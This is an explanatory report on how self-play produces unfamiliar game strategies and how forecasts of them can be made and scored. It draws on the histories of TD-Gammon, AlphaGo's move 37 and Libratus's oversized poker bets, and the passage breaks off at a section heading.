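# Forecasting unfamiliar strategies from self-play AI, and what past surprises show about predicting AI behaviour

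## Self-play, unfamiliar strategies and what a forecast can claim

Self-play trains an artificial intelligence (AI) system by having it play a game against copies or earlier versions of itself. Self-play has helped produce programs that match or exceed the best human players at Go, chess and other games, and some of those programs won in ways that experts had not seen before. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo surprised professionals with move 37 of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. In 2019, simulated agents playing hide-and-seek learned to use the objects around them as tools. Here, an unfamiliar strategy means an effective one that the relevant human experts neither used nor recommended when it appeared. Whether anyone can forecast such strategies depends partly on how self-play produces them and partly on how much the forecast claims.

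### How self-play works

Self-play is a method in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic loop. At each step the learner, or agent, observes the situation and picks an action according to its policy, the rule (usually a neural network) that gives each possible action a probability. The environment changes in response and returns a reward. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward the agent can expect over time. In self-play, the other player is a current or past version of the agent's own policy.

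A toy game shows the steps. Two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile of seven, and whoever takes the last counter wins. One policy plays both sides, at first choosing its moves at random. After each game, the winning side scores +1 and the losing side −1, and training makes the winner's moves slightly more probable and the loser's slightly less. After enough games, the policy has learned to take all the remaining counters whenever one or two are left. This improved policy then becomes the opponent, and the cycle repeats.

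With three counters left, a player who takes one beats a random opponent half the time, because that opponent takes both remaining counters only half the time. Against the improved copy, taking either one or two always loses. The learner therefore has to learn to leave its opponent three counters, which it can do from four or five. Once both copies play this way, six is also a losing position, and the right first move from seven is to take one. Learning then stops because neither copy can improve further.

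In a large game, this process goes on for much longer. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical solitaire version of Go, in which a single player surrounds territory with black stones on an empty board, discovers that the best plan is to line the edge, and has nothing more to learn. Adding an opponent with white stones produces a game that has occupied people for millennia. The paper calls the sequence of challenges that interacting learners set one another an autocurriculum. OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play* describes simulated robots that learned to tackle, duck and feint in contests such as sumo wrestling, though nobody had designed a task around any of those skills. The opponent was always about as good as the learner, so the difficulty was always about right. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues,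 2026) relays a similar account from David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo at Google's laboratory DeepMind. He says that the process keeps whatever works against its present self, and that millions of small discoveries add up to ideas that people have not had.

This loop neither favours nor penalises human habits. The reward in the counter game depends on who took the last counter, and a move that every textbook condemns earns the same credit as a classical one if it wins. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes OpenAI Five, which learned a complex team video game without any record of human play. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, rediscovered several of the standard corner sequences that human players had worked out, and later in training it dropped some of them for variants of its own, as Leibo and colleagues recount. Designers can also introduce human preferences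 themselves. OpenAI's simulated robots at first earned extra rewards for basics such as standing and moving forward (in sumo, for staying near the centre of the ring), which the researchers gradually reduced to zero. Some well-known systems also trained partly on human games.

More training does not guarantee more novelty. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that favours rock and trains against copies of itself can move to paper, then scissors, then back to rock. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) shows that a game of this type splits mathematically into a transitive part, where a player who beats the stronger of two opponents also beats the weaker, and a cyclic part, where no such ranking exists. Plain self-play suits the transitive part. To keep OpenAI Five from cycling through the same strategies, its developers had it play 80% of its games against its latest version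 and 20% against past versions, so that it would not forget how to beat earlier opponents.

### Zero-sum games, general-sum games and equilibrium

Go, chess and the counter game are zero-sum, which means one side's gain is the other side's loss. In a general-sum game, the players can gain or lose together. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two suspects each decide whether to confess or lie without knowing the other's choice. The table uses Zhang and colleagues' numbers. Each cell shows the first player's years in jail, then the second player's.

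| | Second player confesses | Second player lies |
|---|---|---|
| First player confesses | 7, 7 | 1, 8 |
| First player lies | 8, 1 | 2, 2 |

A player's best response is the strategy that does best against the other players' strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, everyone is playing a best response, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. Here confessing is the best response whether the other player confesses (seven years instead of eight) or lies (one instead of two), so the only equilibrium is for both to confess, even though both would be better off if both lied.

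In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria have the same value, and a player using an equilibrium strategy can expect at least that value against any opponent. The rules alone therefore determine the result a forecaster should expect from ideal training, even if nobody can say what the play would look like. Real systems only approach this result, since computing an equilibrium is generally intractable in complex games. General-sum games often have several equilibria, and Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) stress in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that some can be far worse for everyone than others.

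Dharna and colleagues recount experiments with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which the strategies that agents learned depended heavily on the learning algorithm. Agents that trained independently betrayed each other continuously. Agents trained with LOLA, an algorithm that takes into account how their actions will change the opponent's learning, arrived at tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and betrays only an opponent who has betrayed it. A later method, M-FOS, found extortionate strategies that game theorists had described only in the previous decade or so. A forecaster who knew only the rules of the game could not have predicted which of these outcomes would occur.

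### Novelty and the observer

The most careful definition of open-endedness comes from Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. They consider a system that turns out a sequence of artifacts, which may be aircraft designs, research papers or successive game-playing policies, and an observer who tries to predict them. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting the artifact of time T after studying everything up to time t, and E for the expected value. The system is open-ended for that observer if its output meets two conditions:

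- Novelty: for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. Something harder to predict is always on its way.
- Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Studying more of the history always helps.

A television showing random static fails on novelty, because the observer soon knows the distribution and has nothing left to learn. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated channels, what it shows is not learnable.

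Novelty therefore depends on what the observer already knows and can learn. A mouse may find aircraft designs unpredictable but cannot learn from them. An engineering student finds them new and can learn from them, while an alien who knows far more about aerospace may find nothing new in them. An oracle who knew the equilibrium strategy for Go, and judged other players by their results against it, would never find a self-play program novel. A reader who has worked through the counter game is in the same position for that game. An average Go player would be surprised early in the program's training and at some point would stop being able to learn from it.

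By this definition AlphaGo counts as open-ended for human observers, although the rules of Go are short and fixed. An open-ended domain is a broader setting in which no short list of rules fixes the possible actions and goals, so new kinds of behaviour can keep appearing. A domain can be large without being open-ended. Hughes and colleagues cite AdA, an agent trained on 25 billion task variants in a simulated world, where novelty began to level off after about a month. Markets, laboratories and computer networks have no fixed set of tasks, and they contain people who react. Trivedi and colleagues argue that a capable system entering such a setting creates conditions for which no past data exist, and that people may change their behaviour because of the forecast itself.

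### Measuring unfamiliarity

If novelty is relative to an observer, any measure of it has to specify the observer. A model of human play does this most explicitly. Maia, the chess network in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), is based on the design of DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero, but it learned to predict the move a human made instead of the best move. Such a model gives each move a probability, and a strong move with a very low probability is a candidate for an unfamiliar strategy. A separate check on strength is necessary because a blunder can be improbable too.

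However, people often play moves that a model rates as improbable. *Matilda* (2026) uses predictions from a later model, Maia-3, and covers positions in which the human's move fell outside a shortlist of candidates. The mean predicted probability of those moves was 1.75%. A move's predicted probability also depends on whose games the model learned from. A version of Maia trained on players rated 1900 correctly predicted 46% of the moves of much weaker players, rated 1100, which was its lowest result. According to *Chessformer* (2026), Maia-3 learned from fast online games, and its developers discarded moves made under time pressure. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) compared Maia-3 with a model that also takes account of the clock. That model was 1.34 percentage points more accurate overall and 4.92 points more accurate in severe time trouble. A move that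 seems inhuman because Maia-3 gives it a low probability may therefore just have been played in a hurry.

A variant of this approach compares a chess engine with itself. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (Feng, Veeriah and colleagues, 2025) treats a shallow search as a stand-in for intuition and a deep search as the better judgement, and calls a move counter-intuitive when the two disagree enough. In a large online collection, 2.1% of the puzzles meet this criterion. The method needs no model of human players, but it still depends on human judgement because the researchers tuned it on positions that people had already identified as counter-intuitive.

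A simpler test is to check a database of past play to see whether anyone has made the same choice before. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) applied this test to more than 5.8 million moves by Go professionals between 1950 and 2021, identifying the first move in each game that made the whole sequence so far a new one. In the study's data, 99% of opening sequences are new by move 21. Practically any move 37 would therefore count as new, so the test cannot show what was special about AlphaGo's. New moves are also not necessarily good. Before superhuman programs arrived, they scored about 0.61 points lower than familiar moves on the study's index of decision quality, other things being equal. Afterwards, the gap shrank to about 0.09.

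Experts can judge a whole plan, while the other measures assess single moves, and most of the famous cases rely on expert judgement. But experts usually comment after the game, when they know who won, and they cannot always explain their judgements. There is also a selection problem. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts of AI systems that astonished the people who built or studied them. The collection is good evidence that such surprises happen, but it cannot give a base rate (the share of comparable systems that surprised anyone) because it leaves out the systems that behaved as expected.

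### Four levels of forecast

Suppose a laboratory is about to train a new chess program by self-play alone. Someone who wants to predict its play can make claims of rising detail:

1. The system will succeed. Example: it will win a hundred-game match against the strongest existing engine.
2. It will do something experts have not seen. Example: at least one of its wins will turn on a plan that a named panel of grandmasters does not recognise.
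3. The novelty will be of a given kind. Example: the new plans will give up pieces for a lasting advantage in position, as AlphaZero's surprising sacrifices did.
4. It will be this particular strategy. Example: in a stated opening position where the manuals recommend castling, the program will advance the pawn in front of its rook.

From the second level down, each claim includes the one before it, so it can't be more probable than that one. Success is somewhat separate, because a program might win with only familiar moves, or lose the match despite playing one brilliant and unprecedented game.

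The fourth level is especially difficult in games, because anyone who could reliably name a superhuman program's moves in advance could play as well as the program. A forecaster may still be partly right, or right by luck, but can't have a dependable method without a comparable program or a game small enough to solve by hand. In one such game, for example, we can predict that a well-trained policy will take one counter from seven. The third level requires much less, and Trivedi and colleagues are confident at this level even about open-ended settings. They call the reactions of people, institutions and other algorithms to a new system "uncertain in detail but predictable in kind", but they don't attach probabilities to that claim, so nobody can score it.

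### Scoring a forecast

A common measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives the chess program an 80% chance of winning its match scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it wins and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25 every time. The formula also gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Someone who thinks the chance is 80% can expect an average score of 0.16 from saying so, compared with about 0.18 from exaggerating to 95%.

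A single score is weak evidence of skill, since one good result may be luck. A forecast can also score very well without being informative. For example, a forecaster who gives a 99% probability that the next professional Go game will contain a sequence absent from the database will almost certainly be right. It is more useful to compare a forecaster's score with what someone who knew only the base rate would have scored on the same questions.

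"It will surprise us" is a worse forecast, because nobody can score it until someone decides who "us" is and what counts as surprise. After a long match, an enthusiast will always find a move that looks strange, and a sceptic will find an old game with a similar one. The forecaster therefore has to fix the resolution rule, the test that decides whether the forecast came true, before the first game. For the chess program, the rule might be that in the first ten games it plays at least one move to which a named version of Maia-3 gives a probability below 0.5% and which a named engine, at a set search depth, ranks first. Applying the rule to old grandmaster matches would show whether it is too loose. If most of those matches also pass, the threshold has to come down. Given the figures in *Matilda*, a threshold of 2% would probably let in a great many ordinary human moves. The rule will also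 miss some real novelties, such as a new plan made entirely of ordinary-looking moves. A forecaster who cares about those needs to add the panel of grandmasters and agree beforehand on how it will vote.

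## AlphaGo, 2016: the result, the forecasts and move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a winner of 18 world Go titles, by four games to one in Seoul. Two years earlier, several specialists had expected such a win to take another decade. In the second game, the program played move 37, which professionals at first took for a mistake. Before the match, many people had published dates or odds for the win, but hardly anyone had published predictions about how the program would play.

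### The backgammon precedent

The nearest precedent was TD-Gammon, Tesauro's backgammon program from the early 1990s, described in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995). Its neural network estimated how a game would end from any position, and the program chose the legal move with the best estimate. It trained by playing both sides, starting with random play so poor that some games lasted thousands of moves.

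After each move, training pulls the network's earlier estimates towards its latest one:

w(t+1) − w(t) = α [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] Σₖ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k), summed over k = 1 to t

Here w is the network's weights, Y(t) is its estimate at step t, and α is a small learning rate. The gradient ∇Y(k) measures how much each weight affects the estimate at step k, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far back the correction reaches. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Y(t+1).

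With only the checkers' positions as input, the network matched Neurogammon, an earlier program that Tesauro had trained on expert games, after 200,000 games. He then added Neurogammon's hand-made features, so the strongest versions combined self-play with human knowledge. In 1991, version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players. Version 2.1 later lost to former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games.

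TD-Gammon also changed how experts opened backgammon games. For about 30 years, nearly all of them had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", which means moving one checker to a point where the opponent may well hit it, hoping to build a strong position there next turn. In 1992, Robertie published an article with a TD-Gammon rollout, an analysis in which a program plays out each option thousands of times with random dice. Slotting did worse than splitting the two checkers at the back. A few top players tried the split in tournaments and did well, and by 1995 slotting had virtually disappeared from tournament play.

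Tesauro gives a more striking example from the final of the 1988 World Cup. Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player, made a natural-looking play that three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon recommended a different play, which its rollout estimated to be better by nearly a tenth of a point. Because the same program produced both the recommendation and the rollout, this is weaker evidence than the opening change, which players tested in competition.

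Tesauro doubted that the method would transfer easily to Go. Dice push a backgammon learner into varied positions. Without dice, a program can settle into a narrow range of positions and learn a terrible strategy that works when it plays itself, as researchers had already seen in checkers and Go. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver later wrote of "lingering disappointment" that several attempts had failed to repeat the backgammon results in Othello, Go or chess. In July 2014, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto reported in *Go-bot, Go* that learning by self-play had not proved effective in programs designed to play any game from its rules alone.

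A forecaster in 2014 thus had good reason to doubt that self-play would master Go. There was also some reason to think that if it succeeded, experts would have to revise their ideas, since this had happened in backgammon, but a single precedent is very weak evidence.

### When would a program win?

Miles Brundage, a researcher who studied AI forecasting, gathered several earlier predictions in his essay *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, published the day before Lee's first game. The table combines these with others from the period.

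| Date | Forecaster | Expected time until a program beat the best players |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita, extrapolating the progress of Go programs | 4 years |
| June 2012 | Audience at a Turing centenary event, by show of hands | 10 years or more, with one exception |
| 2014 | Rémi Coulom, designer of the program Crazy Stone, in *Wired* | About 10 years |
| 2014 | Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* | About 10 years at the current rate |
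| July 2014 | Schaeffer and colleagues | "Eventually" |
| Early 2015 | Michael Bowling, who worked on computer poker | 5 years at most |

The 2012 vote was held at the Association for Computing Machinery's celebration of Alan Turing's hundredth birthday. About 33 winners of the Turing Award, the field's highest prize, were due to attend, but the moderator polled the whole audience. He started at 90 years and went down in steps of ten. Only one man raised his hand for less than ten years, and the room laughed, but he was right. The poll is poor evidence of what experts believed, because many people never raised a hand and some may have taken "90 years" to mean "within 90 years". The computer-chess pioneer Ken Thompson had also just told the audience how over-optimistic his colleagues had once been about chess.

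The forecasts based on trends disagreed too. Bostrom wrote that programs were gaining about one amateur rank a year. One rank corresponds roughly to one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player puts on the board before the game. In 2012 the program Zen held an amateur rank of 5 dan, and the best humans were probably less than five stones stronger, because professional ranks lie much closer together than amateur ones. At one stone a year, programs would catch up around 2017. Schaeffer and colleagues mentioned that Crazy Stone had beaten a top professional with a four-stone handicap, which would have supported a similar estimate, but they offered no date and noted that progress had slowed.

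Brundage objected that nobody had surveyed experts rigorously, so the claim that "experts" expected a ten-year wait rested on a few selected remarks. He had disputed Coulom's pessimism on Twitter before AlphaGo's first win against a professional became public. Bowling's estimate is weaker evidence of what was forecast, because Brundage reported their conversation only after that win. Brundage also argued that trends based on small teams with modest hardware would understate what a large effort could do. DeepMind put 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo, and its largest version used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs.

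### Two updates, in January and in March

On 27 January 2016, DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to nil the previous October. People then began asking whether Lee Sedol could beat AlphaGo in March, rather than how many years it would take a program to beat a top professional.

In a January poll of Go players, reproduced in the forum thread *Predict AlphaGo on Future of Go Summit in Wuzhen, China* (2017), 71% of votes went to Lee, 19% to AlphaGo, and 9% to "too close to call". Only 10% chose the actual score, 4–1 to AlphaGo. The specialists in Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* were also divided. Hajin Lee, secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50% chance. Jonathan Schaeffer would have bet on the human, though he thought a program might catch up within a year or two.

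These doubts were reasonable on the published evidence. Fan was a much weaker player than Lee, yet he had won two of five informal games played with less thinking time. Brundage put Lee at around 3,500 on the Elo scale, which converts rating differences into chances of winning, and AlphaGo's published rating was above 3,000. A deficit of 400 points would mean only about a 9% chance in each game. To favour AlphaGo, a forecaster had to estimate how much it had improved since October. Brundage used the relationship between hardware and rating in DeepMind's data to estimate the effect of the longer thinking time in the coming match, and found that the extra time alone might bring AlphaGo to Lee's level. After allowing for likely software improvements as well, he gave it "a very good chance" but no number.

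Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) collected numerical forecasts on a public forecasting site. It opened on 2 February and drew 1,224 forecasts from 571 people. On 8 March, the day before the match, the crowd gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning, close to its forecast since early February. Metaculus, another forecasting site, stood at 64%. The crowd's final figure was 98%, but the question closed on 12 March, when AlphaGo had already won the first two games. The 65% forecast has a Brier score of 0.12, better than the 0.25 for Hajin Lee's even odds. Scoring the final figure instead would give 0.0004 and greatly overrate the crowd's foresight.

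Most of the surprise about timing therefore came in January. The Fan Hui result moved informed opinion from "perhaps a decade" to slightly better than even odds, and the Lee match removed most of the remaining doubt. By April 2017, 49 of 53 voters on the same Go forum expected AlphaGo to beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player. AlphaGo beat him the following month.

### How AlphaGo chose move 37

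The AlphaGo that played Lee learned from human games as well as self-play. Silver and Hassabis (2016) explain in *AlphaGo* that DeepMind first trained a policy network on 30 million moves from games between human experts. The network learned to predict the human move 57% of the time, up from the previous record of 44%. DeepMind then improved it through games against other versions of itself and used self-play games to train a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position.

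During a game, a search procedure called Monte Carlo tree search brought these parts together. It explored possible continuations many thousands of times, at each step following the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

P is the probability that the policy network, trained on human games, gave the move. n is the number of times the search has tried the move, N is the number of tries for all moves in the position, and c is a constant. Q is the move's average result so far, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, based on the value network and quick simulated games played to the end. A move that humans would rarely play starts at a disadvantage, which fades as the search gathers results.

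Suppose c is 5 and the search has made 40,000 tries. An untried move with P = 0.0001 starts with Q = 0, so it scores 5 × 0.0001 × 200 = 0.10. A popular move with P = 0.4, 20,000 tries and Q = 0.05 scores about 0.07, so the search tries the unpopular move next. If the results are good, Q rises and the search keeps returning to the move, even though the policy network gave it a low probability. At the end, AlphaGo plays the move that the search has tried most often.

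Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. Players learn to do this on the third or fourth line from the edge, and AlphaGo did it on the fifth. According to Google DeepMind, the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. That number came from the policy network's model of human play, so it measures unfamiliarity in the same way as a low probability from Maia.

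Move 37 stood out because it was improbable and the search still ranked it first, and because AlphaGo went on to win. Low probability alone doesn't make a move brilliant. A Go position can have more than 250 legal moves. If 200 of them each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human, a human would play one of them about once every 50 turns, and most would be bad. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that about a hundred moves later the stone from move 37 was in exactly the right place.

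*Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (Bailey, 2017), the most careful public reconstruction, argues that the value network must have supplied the high rating, because human games had shaped both the policy network's probabilities and the quick simulated games. Bailey inferred this from DeepMind's paper on the version that beat Fan, and DeepMind kept working on the program between that match and move 37. Bailey also concludes that the move was not inevitable. A second AlphaGo trained the same way might never have explored such moves in self-play, and chance in the search might have kept even the actual program from considering it.

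DeepMind's own staff did not expect move 37. In an account published by Dharna and colleagues, Marc Lanctot describes watching the game from the company's London office, where a colleague who knew both Go and AlphaGo's technology was commenting. When the move appeared, the colleague paused and said he would not expect it in a human game. The people in the room spent the next hour or two trying to work out what AlphaGo's plan might be.

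### What later versions kept and what they dropped

After the Lee match, AlphaGo trained on millions more games against itself and began to play openings that contradicted standard advice. DeepMind's *Innovations of AlphaGo* describes an early invasion at the 3-3 point, the intersection three lines in from both edges of a corner. Professionals had long considered this premature because the usual continuation gives the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board. AlphaGo took the corner but conceded less influence by leaving out the last exchanges of that continuation. In another game, it won after placing six stones along the second line, despite a Go proverb that playing there leads to defeat.

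Professionals quickly adopted some of these ideas. Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's top players, won a tournament game with AlphaGo's variation of a complex corner sequence known as the Magic Sword. In May 2017, Ke Jie opened his first game against AlphaGo with a stone on a 3-3 point, a move that AlphaGo favoured but humans rarely played. *AlphaGo's next move* (Hassabis and Silver, 2017) announced the release of 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself. Shi Yue, a former world champion, said they were how he imagined games "from far in the future".

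AlphaGo Zero is a cleaner test of self-play because it began with random moves and no human games. In a 2020 interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver said that over 40 days of training it found all of the human joseki, the standard corner sequences, then replaced some with its own. Leibo and colleagues report only that it found several.

AlphaGo Zero never saw a human game, yet it reproduced much of what human experts knew. Expert knowledge was therefore a fair guide for forecasting part of its play, but a poor guide to which parts of that knowledge the program would later drop. AlphaGo Zero also made its discoveries without a human starting point, which rules out the explanation that AlphaGo's novel play merely extended ideas already present in its training games.

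In the same interview, Silver said it "should come as no surprise" that such systems discover things unknown to humans if left running. Bailey had argued similarly in January 2017 that it would have been more surprising if millions of self-play games had led only to moves that humans already played. Both arguments are sensible and show that someone could have predicted novelty, but they can't count as predictions because they came after move 37.

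### How human play changed

Shin and colleagues measured how professional play changed after AlphaGo. They judged the 5.8 million moves in their data with KataGo, a later superhuman Go program, which generated 58 billion alternative game patterns. They then compared the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's choice. Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* explains that their novelty index covers up to the first 60 moves of each game and is higher when the first new move appears earlier.

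The quality of human Go players' decisions had stayed roughly level for 66 years. It began to climb after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017, and new moves started to appear earlier in games. Before those victories, new moves had contributed less to decision quality, on average, than familiar ones. Scientific American reports that they contributed more afterwards, but the study's own estimate was that, other things being equal, they still contributed slightly less. The researchers found that memorisation of the programs' sequences could not fully explain the better decisions and was unlikely to explain the greater novelty.

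The study compares periods before and after AlphaGo but has no comparison group of professionals who remained unaware of it. It therefore can't separate the effect of AlphaGo's example from the effect of the strong programs that players could soon train with. KataGo, which the study used as its judge, also learned through self-play, so it may favour a style that players picked up from similar programs. In 2022, researchers found that KataGo had a serious weakness. The study claims only that superhuman programs "may have prompted" players to leave traditional strategies.

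Unfamiliar strategies can become familiar quickly as human play changes. Slotting fell out of favour in backgammon within about three years, and professionals were copying AlphaGo's openings within months. A forecast that a program will play an unfamiliar strategy therefore needs to specify the date of the human knowledge used to judge it. Otherwise, a move that shocked players in 2016 could look ordinary to a judge who learned Go in 2020.

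### What anyone foresaw

The forecasters did moderately well on AlphaGo's success. The 65% forecast on Good Judgment Open was better than a coin toss, and Yamashita's extrapolation from 2011 was off by a year. The forecasts of about a decade were too long, though the people who made them did not know that a large, well-funded team was about to start working on the problem.

The closest thing on record to a forecast that AlphaGo would do something experts had not seen came from DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis. He said it was amazing "to see what new things it's going to invent", in comments gathered by the journal *Nature* and reprinted by Scientific American on 27 January 2016, six weeks before the match with Lee Sedol. He clearly expected novelty, but he gave no probability, date or test, and as the program's developer he had reasons to promote it. He also called its style "quite human-like",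 and the referee of the Fan Hui match said that he couldn't tell from the moves which player was the computer. A reader of that article might have expected AlphaGo to win by playing like a very steady professional.

DeepMind could have made a proper forecast with its own tools. For example, it might have predicted that AlphaGo would win at least one game in which it played a move that its search ranked first but its human-trained policy network gave less than a 1 in 1,000 chance. DeepMind could have used the Fan Hui games to check that threshold. Move 37 would have easily met the threshold.

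Nobody appears to have said what kind of novelty to expect, although there was a hint in TD-Gammon's record. Backgammon experts had found the program strongest in vague positional struggles, where judgement matters more than calculation, and its best-known effect was on the opening. A forecaster who applied this to Go could have predicted early, positional moves that the textbooks reject. Move 37, the 3-3 invasion and AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences all fit that description, but the category is broad and easy to choose once the answers are known, which makes the fit less impressive. Tesauro's warnings about games without dice also gave forecasters reason to distrust the comparison with backgammon.

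No one forecast move 37, and DeepMind could not have done so by studying AlphaGo's code. DeepMind's engineers could probably have learned what AlphaGo would play by running it on the position from the second game. They did not have that position before the game, because Lee chose half of the 36 moves leading up to it.

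## Libratus, 2017: oversized bets in poker

In January 2017, a poker program called Libratus beat four leading professionals in a 20-day match at a Pittsburgh casino. Tuomas Sandholm, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, built it with his doctoral student Noam Brown. Libratus often made bets that professionals thought were bad, some as large as 20 times the money already in the pot. A few lines of algebra are enough to show why such large bets can be profitable, whereas nobody could have derived move 37 on paper.

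The match used heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker. Each player holds two private cards, and five shared cards appear in stages over four rounds of betting. A player facing a bet can fold (give up the hand), call (match the bet) or raise. Bets go into the pot. "No-limit" means that a player can bet any amount up to all of their chips. The game is zero-sum like Go, but the players have hidden information. If a player bets only with good cards, the opponent soon learns that a bet means a strong hand, so a sound strategy includes bluffs.

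### How Libratus learned

Libratus learned through counterfactual regret minimisation, a form of self-play. The program plays simulated hands against itself and works out what each available action would have earned, including the actions it did not choose. For every action it keeps a running total called regret. Brown and Sandholm (2017) describe the update:

new regret = old regret + value of the action − average value at that decision

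The average weights each action by its current probability. The most common way to turn regrets into a strategy is to choose each action with probability proportional to its regret, ignoring actions with negative regret.

Suppose the program faces a bet in a new situation, so it gives folding, calling and raising a probability of one third each. In the first simulated hand, folding would earn nothing, calling would win 30 chips and raising would lose 90. The average is −20, so the regret for calling is 30 − (−20) = 50. In the second hand, the program calls with probability 0.71 and never raises. The opponent has different cards, and calling would lose 35 chips while raising would win 70. The average is now 0.71 × −35 = −25.

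| | Fold | Call | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in first hand | 0 | +30 | −90 |
| Regret after first hand | 20 | 50 | −70 |
| Probability in second hand | 29% | 71% | 0% |
| Value in second hand | 0 | −35 | +70 |
| Regret after second hand | 45 | 40 | 25 |
| Probability in third hand | 41% | 36% | 23% |

The program had stopped raising, but it starts again after the second hand because it still calculated what a raise would have earned. Over many hands, its average regret approaches zero. In a two-player zero-sum game, its average strategy then approaches an equilibrium.

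The full game has about 10^161 decision points, far too many to work through. Brown and Sandholm therefore ran the algorithm on a simplified game that grouped similar hands and allowed only a limited set of bet sizes. Libratus used the resulting "blueprint" for the first two betting rounds. From the third round on, it calculated a more detailed strategy during each hand, using a related algorithm. Each night it also worked out responses to about three bet sizes that its opponents had been using and the simplified game had left out.

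Brown and Sandholm describe no neural network in Libratus, although Dharna and colleagues call it "neural-network-based". The only neural network in Brown and Sandholm's paper is part of DeepStack, a rival poker program. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) describes the strategy Libratus used in the first half of the game as a lookup table. Self-play can therefore produce unfamiliar strategies without a neural network.

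Brown and Sandholm write that their techniques use no human data or expert knowledge of poker, but they chose most of the bet sizes available to Libratus based on what earlier top programs had bet. Oversized bets were already among the options, and Libratus learned through self-play when to make them, with which cards and how often.

### The match and the odds against Libratus

Sandholm's previous program, Claudico, played four professionals in 2015 and finished 732,713 chips behind after 80,000 hands, a gap just short of statistical significance. *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015) suggested that, at its rate of improvement, the program might need only another year to become clearly better than the professionals. The Robot Report quoted an estimate of one to three years, and that estimate proved correct.

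Bookmakers rated Libratus's chances much lower. On the first day of the 2017 match, *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"* (Spice, 2017) reported odds of between 4-to-1 and 5-to-1 against Libratus. Those odds imply a 17% to 20% chance of a Libratus win, which gives a Brier score of 0.64 to 0.69, far worse than a coin toss. Betting odds are only a rough guide to belief, since they include the bookmaker's margin and a small market can be badly wrong.

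The professionals were more cautious than the bookmakers but still expected to do better than they did. Jason Les, who had also played Claudico, said on the first day that he didn't know what to expect. After losing, he told Communications of the ACM that he had thought "it would be a lot closer". Jimmy Chou admitted halfway through that he and his colleagues had underestimated the program (Spice and Allen, 2017, *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player*).

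Libratus beat each of the four professionals individually and finished 1,766,250 chips ahead after 120,000 hands, a margin of 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands (the big blind, the larger of two forced opening bets, was 100 chips). To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers paired the professionals and gave one the same cards against Libratus that Libratus held against the other. Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.0002, meaning a result this lopsided would be very unlikely between equal players. The calculation treats the hands as independent even though both sides adapted during the match, but the margin is so large that this hardly matters.

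The professionals had some advantages too, including a log each evening of the cards Libratus had held, even in hands that ended without anyone showing their cards. After six days they were within 50,000 chips of the lead. They then decided to re-raise every hand, according to Engadget's *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017), and began losing heavily.

### Why professionals avoided overbets

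An overbet is a bet larger than the pot. In *Science AMA Series* (2017), Sandholm and Brown said that humans typically bet between half the pot and the whole pot, while Libratus bet anything from a tenth of the pot to 20 times the pot. Dong Kim, who lost the least of the four professionals, estimated that Libratus mixed 10 or 15 bet sizes where most people use one or two. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold* quotes him as saying that Libratus made some of these bets in situations where he had thought they made no sense.

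In a 2023 interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, Brown said that good players ignored overbets because they had come to associate them with bad players, who often bet all their chips for no reason. Sandholm told Engadget that several of the program's tactics, including its huge bets, were also bad play according to poker books and folk wisdom. Brown recalled that during the match, a professional holding the second-best possible hand might spend five minutes deciding whether to call an overbet.

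### A one-street game

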